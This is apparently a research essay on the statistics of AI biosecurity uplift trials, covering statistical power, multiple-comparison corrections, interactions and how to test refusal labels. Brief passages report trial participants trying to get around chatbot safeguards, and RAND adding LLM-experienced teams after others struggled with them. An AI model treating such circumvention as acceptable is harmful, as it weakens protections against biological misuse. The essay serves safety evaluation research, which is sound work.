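Hong and colleagues calculated how much power the trial still had given the internet arm's actual success rate, which was 5 of 76 (6.6%). With an odds ratio of 2, 12.3% of the LLM arm would finish, and the trial would have 36% power to detect the difference. With an odds ratio of 3, 17.4% would finish, and power would be 73%. The trial would therefore probably have missed a near-doubling of the success rate.

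The MDE comes from the same calculation run backwards. A one-sided test with 80% power needs a true effect of 2.49 standard errors. If 20% of the LLM arm could finish, the standard error would be:

√(0.066 × 0.934/76 + 0.20 × 0.80/77) = 5.4 points

Multiplying the standard error by 2.49 gives 13.4 percentage points, the gap between 6.6% and 20%. The LLMs would have had to about triple the success rate for the trial to detect the effect with 80% power.

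These figures are rough, because five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 15%. Over that range, the power to detect an odds ratio of 2 runs from roughly 20% to 50%. Hong and colleagues also switched from their planned z-test to Fisher's exact test because so few people succeeded. Fisher's test tends to be stricter when successes are rare, so the real power was probably somewhat lower than a z-test calculation suggests.

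An effect can also be diluted when participants don't stick to their assigned tools. J-PAL advises dividing the MDE by the difference between the arms in the share of people who used the treatment. If only half of the AI arm used the AI and nobody else did, the MDE would double and the trial would need four times as many people. In this trial, two people in the LLM arm left without ever using the LLMs, and four in the internet arm admitted to some AI use. Even if those four are counted as full users, the MDE rises by only about 9%.

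### Rare successes and easy tasks

Active Site's problem was that few people could finish the task even with help. Trials can also lose information when a task is so easy that most people finish it without help. The table shows roughly how high the success rate with AI must be for a trial with 75 people per arm to have 80% power in a two-sided test.

| Success without AI | Success with AI needed for 80% power | Rise in points | Ratio |
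|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 11 | 12 |
| 5% | 20% | 15 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 27% | 17 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 72% | 22 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 95% | 15 | 1.2 |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 10 | 1.1 |
| 95% | No possible rate | – | – |

A trial can detect a smaller difference in percentage points when success is rare, because p(1 − p) is small and the observed success rate varies less by chance. The MDE at Active Site fell from about 18 points under the planned base rate to 13 under the actual one. But the base rate fell proportionally more, so the smallest detectable ratio rose from about 1.9 to 3.

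It isn't clear whether the percentage-point increase or the ratio matters more for safety. A rise from 1% to 3% could mean many more successes if very many people attempt the task, but a trial of this size would almost certainly miss it. The problem is worse for very hard tasks. Suppose one novice in a thousand could succeed with the internet and five in a thousand with AI. Detecting that fivefold increase would take about 2,900 people per arm.

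Effects are harder to detect on easy tasks because there is little room for improvement. In Active Site's trial, 77.6% of the internet arm succeeded at micropipetting, so about 93% of the LLM arm would have had to succeed for a two-sided test to have 80% power. The same problem arises when experts already score near the top of a grading scale. The AI may save them a lot of work or prevent mistakes that the graders don't check for, but their scores can barely rise.

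Researchers therefore need a good estimate of the base rate before they choose a sample size. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, or longer trials that give people time to finish. Pilots don't always give a good estimate, since one with ten people will usually have no successes if the true rate is 5%.

### What a null result leaves open

A trial with 36% power to detect an effect will miss it almost two times out of three. J-PAL warns that people may still use null results from underpowered studies to end a programme that works. The corresponding mistake with uplift trials would be to relax safeguards on a model because a small trial found no effect.

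For the core sequence at Active Site, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −9.9 to 6.9 points. That is good evidence against the 21.6-point effect the researchers had planned for and the 15-point effect the forecasters had expected. But the interval still includes a doubling of the success rate, which would add only 6.6 points.

The intervals for the separate tasks vary widely in width. More than half of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture, and the interval for that task's risk ratio is 0.97 to 1.62. Only five people in that arm succeeded at RNA quantification, where the interval is 0.57 to 4.43. Neither result was significant, but the cell-culture data are evidence against a doubling of the success rate, while the RNA data are compatible with a fourfold increase.

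Some AI researchers now report a minimum detectable effect (MDE) beside each null result, and uplift researchers could easily do the same. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents trading in markets, found no significant effect from several changes to the set-up. The paper treats the null result for communication between agents as informative, because the study could have detected an effect as small as about 7% of a standard deviation. For strategic prompting, it concludes only that large effects were unlikely.

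### The objection to post-hoc power

Many statisticians distrust power calculations made after a trial has ended. In *The Abuse of Power*, Hoenig and Heisey (2001) criticise calculating power on the assumption that the true effect equals the observed one. This "observed power" adds no information, because it depends only on the p-value and the significance threshold.

In a simple one-sided test, a p-value of 0.05 always corresponds to an observed power of 50%. The p-value for cell culture at Active Site was 0.059, which corresponds to about 47% regardless of the number of participants. Adding that the trial "had only 47% power" would therefore restate the non-significant result without explaining it.

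Hong and colleagues' figures of 36% and 73% avoid this flaw because they assumed odds ratios of 2 and 3 and took only the base rate from their data. Gelman and Carlin defend calculations made after a trial, provided that the assumed effect comes from outside the data. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) points out that "post-hoc power" usually refers to calculations based on the observed effect, which may explain why people sometimes reject both kinds.

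Hoenig and Heisey also object to calculations that use assumed effects, and this objection is harder to answer. The detectable effect is not an upper limit on the true effect, though people often treat it as one, reasoning that a larger effect would have produced a significant result. In one of Hoenig and Heisey's examples, a study estimates an effect of 2 with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01. The data don't refute an effect of 4, which lies inside the interval, even though the study had about 97% power to detect it.

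In Active Site's trial, taking the MDE as the limit would cause the opposite error. A reader would conclude that the true effect was probably below 13 points, but the interval ends at 7. The MDE is suited to planning a trial and to deciding whether a design was likely to find a given effect. Once the results are in, the interval is better for judging how large the effect might be, because it uses the observed data.

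### Why significant results from small trials are too large

A small trial yields a significant result only if the observed effect is large, and when the true effect is modest, that takes luck. People often find such a result especially convincing because the effect showed up despite the small sample, but *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) describes this reasoning as a fallacy.

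Gelman and Carlin measure the problem by assuming a true effect and imagining many repetitions of the same study. Some of the statistically significant estimates will have the wrong sign (a type S error), and the rest will usually be too large (a type M error, for magnitude). The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

Suppose that 20% of people can finish a task with the internet and 30% can finish it with AI, and that a trial has 25 people per arm. The standard error is then:

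√((0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7)/25) = 12.2 points

To be significant, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 times the standard error, or 24 points. The true effect is only 10 points, so every significant result in the right direction is more than twice the true effect. Significant estimates average about 30 points in absolute value, three times the true effect (an exaggeration ratio of 3). Of a thousand such trials, about 130 would give significant results, and about three of those would wrongly suggest that AI made people worse.

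The problem shrinks quickly as power rises. Gelman and Carlin calculate that at 80% power, significant results exaggerate the true effect by a factor of 1.12 on average and have about a one-in-a-million chance of having the wrong sign. Overestimation becomes a serious concern when power falls below about 50%, and wrong signs when it falls below about 10%. Even a large sample can have power this low. In one of their examples, a survey of 2,972 people found a significant 8-percentage-point difference in the sex ratio of children between attractive and less attractive parents. If the true difference were one point, which they consider implausibly large, a significant result from that survey would exaggerate it about eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

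Underpowered trials are also common in medicine. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) analysed 23,747 clinical trials and estimated that the median trial had only 13% power to detect the true effect of its treatment. At that power, a significant result would overstate the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. They don't blame the low power mainly on bad planning, because researchers usually plan for 80% or 90% power to detect an effect they consider worthwhile, and many treatments do less than hoped. The true effect in Active Site's trial may also have been smaller than the one it was planned to detect.

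Confidence intervals don't fully solve the problem if readers look only at significant results. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that when power is below 50%, the intervals around significant results contain the true effect less often than they should. According to the paper, a stricter threshold can also make exaggeration worse, because an estimate has to be larger to pass. This is a drawback of requiring a p-value below 0.5% in small uplift trials, although the stricter threshold prevents some false alarms.

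Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, calls type S errors conceptually incoherent. He and his colleagues argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that researchers should instead report the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that could be significant (24 points in the example above). Gelman replied that he rarely calculates type S and M errors in his own work because he rarely selects results by significance, but that he still recommends them to people who do. Both sides accept that selection inflates estimates. The critical effect size has the practical advantage that readers can calculate it without guessing the true effect. In the example, a reader who expected an effect of about 10 points would see that an estimate that size could not be significant.

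Gupta and colleagues singled out the radiological domain because its estimates were large and significant, so the true uplift there was probably somewhat smaller than the measured one. The developers' later changes to the model may well have reduced uplift, but some of the fall on the second test could have happened without them, because an unusually high estimate tends to be followed by a lower one.

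## What happens when one effect is divided among many categories?

With 75 people per arm, an uplift trial can reliably detect a total effect of about 23 points. A refusal label depends on the marginal effect of refusing one category, which may be much smaller.

### What refusing one category changes

A category's marginal effect is the success rate with full access minus the success rate with that category withheld. An access trial measures only the first of these rates, so researchers have to assume something about how the total uplift is divided among the categories.

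Suppose 40% of people finish a task with the internet, 60% finish it with AI, and the AI's help falls into ten categories.

The effects of the categories may add up, with each category getting a different two people in every hundred past an obstacle. The categories may instead substitute for each other. For example, if the AI can explain ten methods of reaching the same result, a user who can't get help with one method asks about the next.

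Alternatively, each of the ten categories may be a necessary step. People who lack the AI's answer on any one step would get stuck there, and the other nine answers wouldn't help them, so refusing any single category would lower success to 40%.

| How the categories combine | Effect of refusing one | Ten such effects added together | Effect of refusing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 2 points | 20 points | 20 points |
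| They substitute for each other | 0 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| Each is a necessary step | 20 points | 200 points | 20 points |

A category has a meaningful "share" of the uplift only when the categories' separate effects add up to the total. If the ten categories are substitutes, removing any one changes nothing, so their marginal effects sum to zero even though the AI helps. If each is a necessary step, removing any one eliminates the whole uplift, so the marginal effects sum to ten times the uplift.

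The effect of a label can also depend on the labels already in force. If the categories are substitutes and the developer already refuses nine of them, refusing the tenth removes the full 20 points. If they are necessary steps and the developer already refuses one, refusing the other nine removes nothing more and still denies legitimate users those answers. Strictly speaking, a developer has to evaluate the labels as a set, and ten categories allow 1,024 sets.

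Most real tasks probably mix these cases. The planning figures that Hong and colleagues used for the three core tasks at Active Site make a convenient example. The planners expected LLMs to help a lot with cloning and virus production but only slightly with cell culture. Suppose that refusing one of these topics would return success at that task to the internet arm's rate and leave the other two tasks alone. A simplified version of the planners' calculation then gives these results:

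| LLM help available | Finish the core sequence | Fall from full access | People per arm needed to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three topics | 39% | – | – |
| All except cloning | 27% | 12 points | 220 |
| All except virus production | 29% | 10 points | 330 |
| All except cell culture | 37% | 3 points | 5,500 |
| None | 19% | 21 points | – |

The three separate falls add up to about 25 points, more than the total uplift of 21, because help with one task matters more for people who can also do the others. Cloning would have looked like the best single label to refuse. In the actual trial, though, the LLM arm did slightly worse at cloning than the internet arm, so refusing cloning answers might have prevented nothing.

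A task can require a step without requiring an AI's help with that step. In Active Site's trial, nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture, yet 55% of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture using the web instead of an LLM. An expert can often say which steps a task requires, but that doesn't establish how many people would fail a step if a chatbot refused to help with it.

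### How many people ten categories would take

When success rates are close to 50%, the formula for the minimum detectable effect (MDE) can be rearranged to give the number of people needed per arm for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level:

n = 3.92 / d²

Detecting an effect takes 3.92/d² people per arm, where d is the effect as a proportion. For a 20-point effect, d is 0.20, so the trial needs 3.92/0.04, or 98 people per arm. If that effect is the sum of equal contributions from ten categories, refusing one category has an effect of 2 points. Detecting that takes 3.92/0.0004, or 9,800 people per arm, which is a hundred times as many.

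The table extends the example to other numbers of categories. Two of its columns include a correction for testing several categories at once, which makes each test stricter.

| Categories | Effect of each if they add up | People per arm | People per arm, corrected | People per arm if each is necessary, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 2 | 10 points | 390 | 480 | 120 |
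| 5 | 4 points | 2,450 | 3,650 | 150 |
| 10 | 2 points | 9,800 | 16,600 | 170 |
| 50 | 0.4 points | 245,000 | 534,000 | 210 |

These numbers are per arm, and a trial that withheld one category at a time would need eleven arms for ten categories, one with full access and ten that each lack one category. At 16,600 people per arm, that is about 183,000 people. A factorial design, which varies several categories at once, could use the same people for more than one comparison, but it wouldn't make a 2-point effect any larger. If 20 points of uplift were spread evenly over the 542 prompts in SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, testing a single prompt would take about 29 million people per arm.

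Almost none of this growth occurs in the necessary-step case, because refusing any category removes the full 20 points however many categories there are. Each arm needs more people only because of the correction. Eleven arms of 170 people would total fewer than 2,000, which is expensive but conceivable. If a developer already knew that the AI's help with every step was necessary, it wouldn't even need the separate tests, because the total uplift from an ordinary access trial would equal the marginal effect of each refusal.

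An uneven split also makes the largest effect easier to detect. Suppose one category contributes 11 points and the other nine contribute 1 point each. Detecting the large effect would take about 320 people per arm, while detecting each small one would take 39,200. A trial too small to detect the other effects can therefore still identify a dominant category, which may be most of what a developer needs.

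When categories are substitutes, a larger trial doesn't help, because refusing any one of them alone has no effect. After ten null results, a developer might allow all ten categories, although refusing them together would remove 20 points. Researchers could detect this combined effect by withholding the whole group from one arm, which again takes only 98 people per arm. To choose the group, they would need some idea beforehand of which answers can replace each other.

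Showing that a refusal makes no difference also takes a large sample. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for this purpose. Researchers choose a margin in advance and test whether the effect lies inside it, instead of treating a non-significant difference as evidence of safety. If the true effect of refusing a category is zero, showing with 80% power that it is less than 2 points in either direction takes about 10,700 people per arm, slightly more than are needed to detect a 2-point effect.

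### Correcting for many tests

Researchers correct for multiple tests because false positives accumulate. If ten categories have no effect and researchers test each one independently at the 5% level, they have a 40% chance of at least one significant result. With 50 tests, the chance is 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of ten tests uses a threshold of 0.5%. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

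In the ten-category example, the correction raises the required sample from 9,800 to about 16,600 per arm, a factor of 1.7. Dividing the effect had already multiplied the sample by 100, so for refusal labels the small size of the effects is by far the bigger obstacle.

Corrections reduce power more when the number of participants is fixed. A trial with 98 people per arm has 80% power to detect a 20-point effect in a single test. If that test is one of ten and has to meet a 0.5% significance threshold, its power falls to 50%.

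Whether this is a good trade depends on whether it is worse to block harmless answers (a false positive) or to leave a dangerous answer available (a false negative). Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about false negatives, so they want lenient corrections and ask researchers to publish both raw and corrected p-values with full effect sizes and intervals. Readers can then apply their own standard. Partial pooling, which estimates all the effects together, is another way to limit false positives.

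Hong and colleagues made no correction for testing several laboratory tasks. They argued that each task reflects a distinct skill and that adjusting would be too conservative. But even if the skills are distinct, four independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive 19% of the time when there is no real effect. The decision didn't affect the main results, since no task reached significance even without a correction. It does matter for the people who attended regularly, whose success at cell culture was significantly higher with LLMs (p = 0.025). That result would not be significant under a Bonferroni correction for the four tasks after micropipetting, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125.

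### OpenAI's fifty comparisons

The best-known dispute about multiple testing in uplift research concerns the GPT-4 trial in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Biologists and students took part, with 25 people in each of four arms. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote one task for each of five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI compared the arms on accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how difficult participants found the tasks.

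Five stages, five measures and two groups of participants make 50 comparisons. OpenAI used one-sided tests with a Bonferroni correction, and none of the differences was significant. If it divided the 5% significance threshold by all 50 comparisons, each needed a p-value below 0.1%. With 25 people per arm, that stricter threshold raises the minimum detectable effect from about 0.7 standard deviations to 1.1, so GPT-4 would have needed an extremely large effect on a single stage for the result to be significant.

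OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. But it added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only that and not corrected for multiple comparisons. The same data could therefore give a significant or a non-significant result, depending on how many comparisons OpenAI made.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI was asking only one question, whether an LLM makes people more accurate, and that this question was obvious in advance. Bonferroni corrections, he wrote, are meant for fishing expeditions, in which researchers try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whatever turns up. He thought OpenAI should have combined the accuracy scores and run a simple test, and that by applying the correction it had hidden, probably by accident, a result that ought to worry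 people. He also objected that 25 people per arm was too few to show that GPT-4 had no important effect.

Some of Marcus's readers objected that OpenAI had reported dozens of outcomes, and that uncorrected tests on small samples had already produced many false findings in psychology. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported the dispute without taking a side and noted that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants. He also wrote that the results would have been significant without the correction, a broader claim than OpenAI's footnote about total accuracy.

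OpenAI had itself warned against relying on statistical significance. It wrote that standard methods mainly guard against false positives, while false negatives may be much more harmful when assessing whether a model is dangerous. Marcus raised a similar concern, but OpenAI still led with the statistically corrected result.

Marcus asked whether GPT-4 improves accuracy overall, and he is right that this question needs only one test. Correcting that test for 49 other comparisons makes little sense. His case would be stronger if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main outcome before seeing the data, and he called for a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test.

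Marcus's argument doesn't extend to the separate stages. He highlighted the formulation task, in which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of 25 without it, and said this made experts four times more likely to succeed. If GPT-4 made no difference, chance would put at least four of the five successes in the GPT-4 arm about 17% of the time, and formulation was one of ten combinations of stage and group he could have picked. A developer who labelled formulation answers as dangerous on this evidence would be making the kind of selection that corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to discourage.

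He also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better by this measure at all five stages, and that the chance of five coin tosses all landing heads is only 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 arm happened to get the better biologists, all five comparisons would tend to favor that arm, so they are much weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be.

The trial's design makes the stage results even harder to turn into labels. Each task involved a different biological agent and process, a sensible precaution to keep participants from learning how to make a particular weapon. But this means the tasks don't form a chain, so the trial can't show whether help at one stage substitutes for help at another or depends on it.

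Within a task, however, the scoring treated steps as necessary. Participants who missed an early step got no accuracy points for more advanced steps in the same part of the task. Walsh observed that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who got nothing right. OpenAI's reason was that failure at a basic step would prevent later success. For labels, the drawback is that useful answers about late steps could fail to raise the scores of people who had missed an earlier one.

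The trial also came close to testing refusals, because only the experts had the version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. By one automated count, which included a few technical errors, refusals appeared in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. OpenAI noticed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards.

Accuracy rose more among the experts, but refusals may not explain the difference, because the two groups also differed in expertise and OpenAI didn't randomly assign the version of the model. The difference between the gains is also only 0.63 points, and its standard error would be about 0.8 if scores had a standard deviation of two points. Randomly assigning students to the two versions would have given an estimate of what refusals prevent, at least for the model's refusals as a whole.

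### Why ranking categories is harder than detecting effects

A developer may only need to know which categories matter most, so that refusals can start there, rather than the exact effect of every category. But a ranking depends on the differences between effects, which are harder to measure than the effects themselves.

Statisticians call such a difference an interaction. Andrew Gelman, in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), explains why it takes so many people. Suppose a trial has N people in total. Half have AI, and half of each arm work on task A while the other half work on task B. The average effect of AI compares two groups of N/2 people. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, the standard error is:

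√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction is the effect on task A minus the effect on task B. It involves four groups of N/4 people, and the luck in all four contributes to the error:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error is twice as large, so detecting an interaction the same size as the average effect takes four times as many people. If the interaction is half that size, it takes sixteen times as many. Gelman's longer explanation, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), works through several combinations of effects. With success rates near 50%, they lead to the following totals:

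| Effect on task A | Effect on task B | Average effect | Difference | Total people to detect the average | Total people to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 40 points | 20 points | 40 points | 196 | 196 |
| 10 points | 30 points | 20 points | 20 points | 196 | 784 |
| 15 points | 25 points | 20 points | 10 points | 196 | 3,136 |

The factor of sixteen is therefore a rule of thumb based on a guess about the size of the interaction. Gelman thinks an interaction half the size of the average effect is a reasonable starting point when a treatment works fairly consistently. Some of his readers objected that interactions don't have to be smaller than average effects mathematically, and he agreed that the factor changes with the context. AI help could easily vary more than a typical medical treatment does. A model's explanations may be perfect for one technique and made-up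 nonsense for another, in which case the first row of the table could be the realistic one.

If the third row is closer to the truth, a trial with 196 people has 80% power to detect the average effect but 10% power to detect the difference between the tasks. The few statistically significant differences would average about 34 points, although the true difference is 10. Gelman advises researchers to accept a lot of uncertainty about interactions and stop expecting them to be significant.

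The same arithmetic applies to the marginal effects of refusal. Detecting a 2-point effect takes two arms of 9,800 people each, or 19,600 in total. If researchers tested two categories in separate comparisons, detecting a 2-point difference *between* their effects would take 78,400 people. They can reduce that to 19,600 by withholding a different category from each of two arms and comparing those arms directly, since the full-access rate cancels out. But two categories that contribute around 2 points each are likely to differ by less than 2 points, and halving the difference quadruples the required sample.

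Researchers in medicine have known about this problem for a long time and still don't always plan for it. *Motor control or graded activity exercises for chronic low back pain* based its sample size on the interactions it was designed to detect, citing simulations in which a trial could detect an interaction as reliably as a treatment effect only if the interaction was twice as large. By contrast, *Gonadotropin therapy in idiopathic hypogonadal non-obstructive azoospermia (APHRODITE Groups 3–4)*, a plan for a fertility trial, calculates that 388 people per arm are enough to detect a 10-point effect. It then says that about 860 people in total are also enough to detect a 10-point difference between the effects in two groups of patients. By Gelman's formula, the power to detect that difference would be only about 30%, even if the groups were equal in size.

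Many researchers mistakenly avoid the problem by testing each category separately. When they find a significant effect in one category but not in another, they conclude that the treatment works better in the first. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this error among the likely reasons why so many small studies appear to have found interactions. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* recommends testing the interaction itself instead of testing each subgroup.

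The success rates in the Active Site trial don't establish that LLMs helped more with cell culture than with cloning. Among regular attenders, the LLM arm did significantly better at cell culture but not at cloning, but this doesn't show that the two effects differ. In the full trial, the effects were 13.6 points for cell culture and −2.8 for cloning, a difference of about 16 points, with a rough 95% interval from −3 to 36. This interval treats the two tasks as independent, although the same people did both, so the true interval may be somewhat narrower. LLMs may well have been more useful for cell culture, and the participants' transcripts also suggest this.

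Even the order of the estimates depends on the scale used. In percentage points, cell culture had the largest effect and RNA quantification one of the smaller ones. As risk ratios, RNA quantification comes first at 1.58, followed by virus production at 1.54 and cell culture at 1.25. The order changes because more than half of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture and very few succeeded at the other two tasks. A developer who wanted to refuse the "most uplifting" topic would have to choose one of these scales before looking at the data.

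RAND's early planning trial had too few teams to show in which scenario a particular chatbot helped most. According to Walsh, its 15 teams worked on four scenarios, and in each scenario one team had one chatbot and another team had a different one. Comparing a chatbot's effect across scenarios would therefore mean comparing single teams, so nobody could separate the effect of the scenario from the effect of the people on the team. After other teams had struggled to get past the chatbots' safeguards, RAND added a group with a lot of LLM experience, and the group's average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had an LLM.

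### Subgroups at Active Site

Some labels, such as those on BioTIER's dual-use prompts, depend on who is asking. To support such a label with trial evidence, researchers would have to show that AI helps some kinds of people more than others, which is another interaction.

Hong and colleagues looked for differences of this kind only in cell culture, because too few people succeeded at their other tasks. Across both arms, 95 people succeeded at cell culture, 26 at cloning, 23 at virus production and 13 at RNA quantification. Dividing the 23 successes in virus production by arm and by high or low experience would leave about six in each group.

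For each characteristic, the study estimated how much the LLMs' odds ratio changed when a participant scored one standard deviation higher. A value of 1 means that the LLMs helped participants equally regardless of their score, and 0.5 means that the odds ratio halved.

| Characteristic | Change in the LLMs' odds ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Biology experience | × 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 |
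| LLM experience | × 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 |
| Nonverbal reasoning | × 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 |
| YouTube searches | × 0.66 (0.27 to 1.65) | 0.38 |

None of these results is significant, and Hong and colleagues say they found no subgroup with a substantially different effect. But the intervals are so wide that large differences could easily exist. For nonverbal reasoning, the odds ratio could more than halve or more than double with each standard deviation. The estimate for LLM experience suggests that, contrary to what one might expect, people who had used LLMs more beforehand benefited less, but the data are also compatible with a small difference in the other direction.

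The nonverbal reasoning results also show why the interaction test matters. People who scored higher on the reasoning test were significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture in the internet arm (odds ratio 1.95, p = 0.020) but not in the LLM arm (odds ratio 1.84, p = 0.075). The two odds ratios are almost the same, and the test of the difference between them gave a p-value of 0.90, so the difference in significance is not evidence that LLMs made reasoning ability less important.

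## Do more measurements per person make up for few people?

Testing the effect of refusing one category can take thousands of people, and few uplift trials have had more than 150. Researchers can instead collect more data from each person, for example by asking forty questions instead of one, or by recording how far someone gets as well as whether they finish. This gives a more precise estimate of the effect of AI access. It doesn't fully replace recruiting more people, because one person's answers tend to be similar to each other. It also doesn't show which of the AI's answers made the difference.

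### Ten people and 206 questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* is the main example of repeated measurement in an uplift trial. Researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio recruited two groups of novices. Ten people from backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between one task with LLMs and the next with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Most did a single coding task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without LLMs.

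The LLMs included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Unlike in the Active Site trial, participants could run into refusals.

| Benchmark | Tasks | People per task | Time limit per task | Score with internet only | Score with LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 2 | 1.5 hours | 5% | 28% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours | 10% | 41% |
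| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours | Lower | 25% |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 2 | 1.5 hours | Lower | 42% |
| World Class Biology | 20 | 2 | 6 hours | Lower | Higher |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 1 | 4 hours | Lower | 28% |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 3 | 15 | 5 hours | 17% on one task | 78% on the same task |
| Long-Form Virology | 1 | 15 | 13 hours | 58% | 53% |

The researchers don't specify whether "people per task" means the total or the number in each condition. The four coding tasks would need 60 attempts if it means the total and 120 if it means the number in each condition. The 60 fits better with 47 people who mostly did one task each. Either way, the ten people who alternated made about 87% of all the attempts.

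People with LLMs did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The researchers summarise this by calling novices with LLMs 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high. The odds ratio is higher because it also reflects the fall in wrong answers from 95% to 83%:

(17/5) × (95/83) ≈ 3.9

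Rounding can explain the remaining gap between 3.9 and 4.16. If accuracy without LLMs is 5%, the interval for the odds ratio implies that accuracy with LLMs is between about 2.4 and 5.3 times as high.

Most of the scores in the table are well above 17%. The 5% and 17% are adjusted figures, and the researchers don't describe the model that produced them. Such models often estimate the chance that a typical person gets a typical question right, which can be much lower than the average score if some questions are easy.

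Long-Form Virology was the one benchmark without a gain. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so participants had to interpret a source instead of finding one. They suspect that this removed much of the LLMs' advantage, and Scale Labs gives the same explanation in its summary of the study. They had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for the last part, so they had to drop three of its ten grading criteria. The null result is weak evidence in any case, because the minimum detectable effect is about 1.4 standard deviations with 15 people in total and still about 1.0 with 15 in each condition.

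Novices with LLMs outscored experts with only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices averaged 28% and the experts 22%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30, so the comparison favours the novices. LLMs working alone often did better than novices using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the LLMs alone scored 49%, about twice the novices' score, which suggests that more skilled users could have scored higher with them.

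### What forty answers from one person are worth

If ten people each answer 40 questions, the 400 answers contain less information than one answer from each of 400 people. Someone who is good at searching the web will do well on many of the questions, so her eleventh answer is partly predictable from her first ten. Statisticians call this similarity between measurements from the same person, or on the same question, clustering.

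Let r be the correlation between two answers from the same person, and σ² the variance of a single answer. The average of m answers from that person then has a variance of:

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The mean of m independent answers would have a variance of σ²/m. Because each answer has correlation r with the m − 1 others, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

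With 40 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.1, or 4.9, so 400 answers from ten people are worth about 82 independent ones. If each person answers another 40 questions, the design effect rises to 8.9 and the 800 answers are worth about 90. The second 40 questions take as long as the first but add the equivalent of only about eight independent answers. Recruiting ten more people to answer the original 40 would add about 82. At this correlation, each person can contribute no more information than ten independent answers would, however many questions they answer.

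This calculation is for trials that keep each person in one arm. When people alternate between arms, researchers can compare each person's answers with and without LLMs. Differences in how much people benefit from LLMs still matter, but general ability largely cancels out. For this reason, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, recommend putting people in both conditions whenever possible. They also warn about carry-over, which could easily occur here. A participant who learned some virology from an LLM on Monday might use it on Tuesday's internet-only question, which would make the measured uplift too small.

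It isn't clear how fully the interval around 4.16 allows for clustering. If the calculation left out clustering entirely and the design effect were 4.9, the correct interval would run from about 1.4 to 12. The true design effect is probably much smaller, because most of the data came from people who alternated. But even the wider interval would be good evidence that LLMs helped on these questions.

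Clustering also affects a finding about safeguards. The researchers report that 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. The percentages for this group are consistent with 69 of 77 cases, but only 57 people took part in the whole study, so some must have been counted more than once, perhaps once for each benchmark they worked on. The figure also relies on participants' own notes, and someone who met a refusal might not have mentioned it.

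### Why questions are a sample too

A refusal label covers requests that nobody has written yet. To support one, a trial has to show how much AI helps with questions of a certain kind, including ones it didn't test. The trial's questions are therefore a sample from a larger set, just as its participants are a sample of the people who might misuse a model.

Judd and colleagues argue that psychologists often forget this. A researcher who studies memory with a list of words, for example, usually wants to draw conclusions about words in general. If the analysis treats the list as fixed, it will too often produce significant results that disappear when the words change. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that anyone repeating such an experiment choose new stimuli as well as new people, and often more of them.

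A shortage of questions also limits statistical power. Judd and colleagues give an example in which people respond to two sets of items, and researchers look for a difference of half a standard deviation between the sets. If there are eight items in total and they account for 30% of the variation, power levels off at about 20% however many people take part. With 32 items, it levels off at about 70%.

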